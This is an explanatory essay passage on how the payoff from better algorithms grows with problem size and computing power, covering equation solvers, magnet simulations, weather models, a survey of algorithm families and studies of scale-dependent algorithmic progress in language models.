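Faster hardware can increase the gain from a better algorithm by making larger problems practical. Suppose an old method takes nᵃ operations for a problem of size n and a new one takes nᵇ, where b is smaller than a. The algorithmic gain is then n^(a−b). If a computer becomes H times faster, the new method can solve a problem H^(1/b) times larger in the same time. At that larger size, the gain is H^((a−b)/b) times greater. The next table applies this to four changes of method, ignoring logarithmic factors.

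| Change of method | a | b | Growth in the gain when the computer doubles in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banded elimination to multigrid | 7 | 3 | 2.5-fold |
| Single spins to clusters (two-dimensional magnet) | 4.17 | 2.3 | 1.8-fold |
| Over-relaxation to multigrid | 4 | 3 | 1.26-fold |
| Short to long time steps in a weather model | 4 | 4 | None |

On this account, fields with the most computing power should gain the most from better algorithms, provided that someone finds a method whose running time grows with a smaller power of the problem size. This explains a contrast that scarcity can't. Physicists who simulated magnets and forecasters at ECMWF both used large computers, but only the physicists found a method whose advantage kept growing with the size of the problem. ECMWF's longer time steps reduced computation by roughly the same factor even after its hardware became 28 million times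 faster.

A larger gain doesn't always mean a larger share, because hardware keeps improving after the exponent has reached its minimum.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, measured how often algorithms improve across computer science. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, where a family is a set of methods for the same problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if the number of steps it needed in the worst case grew more slowly with problem size. Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year. These large gains usually came from replacing a method whose number of steps grew exponentially with problem size with one whose number of steps grew as a power of problem size.

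| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved as fast as hardware only at a problem size of about a trillion. In nearest-neighbour search, the gain rises from 15-fold for 100 items to about 4 million-fold for 100 million. Large problems therefore benefit more in some families, but about half of all families gave no extra gain to people with large computers.

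These figures also cast doubt on Hanson's coincidence, since algorithms typically improved much more slowly than hardware at the problem sizes most people work with. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known by then, but the rate fell in later decades while computers kept getting faster. Sherry and Thompson suggest that it fell because some algorithms had reached their theoretical limits, the easy discoveries had run out, or researchers had turned to approximate methods.

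The survey is a limited test of the cases here. It covers only problems with exact answers, and Sherry and Thompson set weather prediction aside as not strictly comparable. Every gain they count grows with problem size by definition, so they can't compare such gains with constant savings like ECMWF's. They ignored constant factors after finding that including them made almost no difference at a problem size of a million in the 65% of families whose operation counts they could reconstruct. Constants matter more for Poisson's equation, where realistic values remove a good part of the gain on Keyes's grid.

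### Who chose the examples

Sherry and Thompson began their survey because they distrusted famous examples. In 2010 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processors. According to Sherry and Thompson, the council's evidence came only from linear solvers.

People with something to promote reported most of the larger gains in the table of cases. Keyes's and Jardin's charts appeared in reports that recommended more spending on simulation, and Rice had helped to design some of the methods in the 1976 count. A draft of Grace's survey, which Hanson quoted, describes its physics simulations as "selected after the fact to exhibit performance increases due to software".

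A rough comparison with Sherry and Thompson's figures suggests that algorithms for Poisson's equation improved about two to four times as fast as those for a typical problem. Sherry and Thompson chose problems that textbook authors considered important, and they measured progress from the first algorithm in each family, which was often crude. The equivalent for Poisson's equation is banded elimination. On a grid with a million points, going from elimination to multigrid is a gain of 10⁸, which is 65% a year from 1947 to 1984, or 29% a year if the period runs to 2019. The median family improved by 15% a year at that size.

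The choice of baseline often affects the reported gain more than the choice of field does. For example, a fairer baseline cuts Keyes's gain from 17 million to 384.

Selection can't be the whole explanation, though. Multigrid still outperforms over-relaxation 1,600-fold on TaihuLight's grid, and several groups have measured how the two kinds of magnet simulation slow down as the grid grows. ECMWF also had reason to advertise its work, yet its measured gain was only sixfold. Selection probably accounts for much of the difference between the advertised gains and those measured against a fair baseline. Problem structure better explains why the fairly measured gains are large in some fields and small in others.

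### Scale-dependent gains in language models

The closest parallel in AI is the study by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012–2023. They replaced the newer components of a small Transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Even with published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better training data, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

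They then tested whether the gains grew with training compute. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and, over a similar range of sizes, LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the design that Transformers replaced. To each set of results they fitted a curve of the form

E = A × C^(−α)

where E is the error above the unavoidable minimum and C is the training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for a version without the later improvements, and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with C FLOPs, an LSTM needs an amount of computing that grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

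Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives these gains:

| Change | Gain in 2023 |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between the amount of data and the number of parameters | 3.7 |
| All other changes tested or taken from published estimates | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total would be about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues put the hardware gain over ten years at 32-fold, so the algorithmic share is about 46% for this small run and 70% for the large one. The simple form of the compute-scarcity hypothesis predicts a larger algorithmic share for the small run.

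In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in smaller experiments. Changes expected to help at any scale cut the computing needed by up to 3.5-fold. Changes expected to help mainly at large scale worsened small networks and made little net difference as the networks grew.

The main weakness of Gundlach and colleagues' result is that it extrapolates from LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs, about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget. When they made the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the error at 10¹⁶ FLOPs as measured, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their ICML 2026 abstract gives a total of 6,930 instead of 3,360. They also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, because researchers have spent far more effort on scaling Transformers. In that case, the LSTM would be another weak baseline.

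Most replies accept that scale matters but disagree about how much it explains:

- **Better data.** Ho, writing for Epoch AI, largely accepted the argument but objected to extrapolating over five orders of magnitude and to leaving out experiments on data. Models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which Ho thought better data explained more easily. Fogelson, one of Gundlach's coauthors, replied to another reader that the paper doesn't claim data must fill the remaining gap.
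- **A larger role for scale.** Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the paper understates the effect. It counts mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Two other studies found gains that grew with computing, one reaching sevenfold at 10²² FLOPs and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰.
- **Little new invention.** *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) puts the gain from changes to the learning algorithm since 2018 at less than tenfold, apart from the Transformer itself. If a Transformer's lead over an LSTM grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025 only because training runs got larger, the usual method would record progress of about 39% a year although nobody had improved the algorithm.

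Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer an interpretation that revives part of the scarcity explanation. They illustrate extreme scale dependence with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T grows too. But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large budgets because budgets were growing, and so had little reason to look for others. Under a lasting limit on computing, researchers might get better at using small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Scarcity would then affect which algorithms people find, and the historical record can't show how many they would find under such a limit.

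Ho and colleagues' original estimate has a separate problem, because it comes from models that companies chose to build. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that companies decide how much data and computing to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If companies with better algorithms train on less data, the statistical model underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much progress to algorithms. If they train on more, the error goes the other way. Controlled experiments suggest that data matters about nine times as much as Ho and colleagues' fit implied, which as a first guess would make their rate of algorithmic progress nine times too high. Ho called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", though Whitfill warns that other differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy.

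This uncertainty distinguishes language models from equation solvers. Mathematicians can prove how the work of multigrid or over-relaxation grows with the grid, so a calculation for a grid of 16,384 points per side doesn't depend on extending a trend from smaller ones. Stonko and colleagues' sweep counts also matched the theory closely, although constant factors and slow memory can make a solver's real gain smaller than the operation count implies. The exponents for Transformers and LSTMs come only from curves fitted to small training runs. No theorem guarantees that they hold for large runs, so the estimated growth rate may be wrong.
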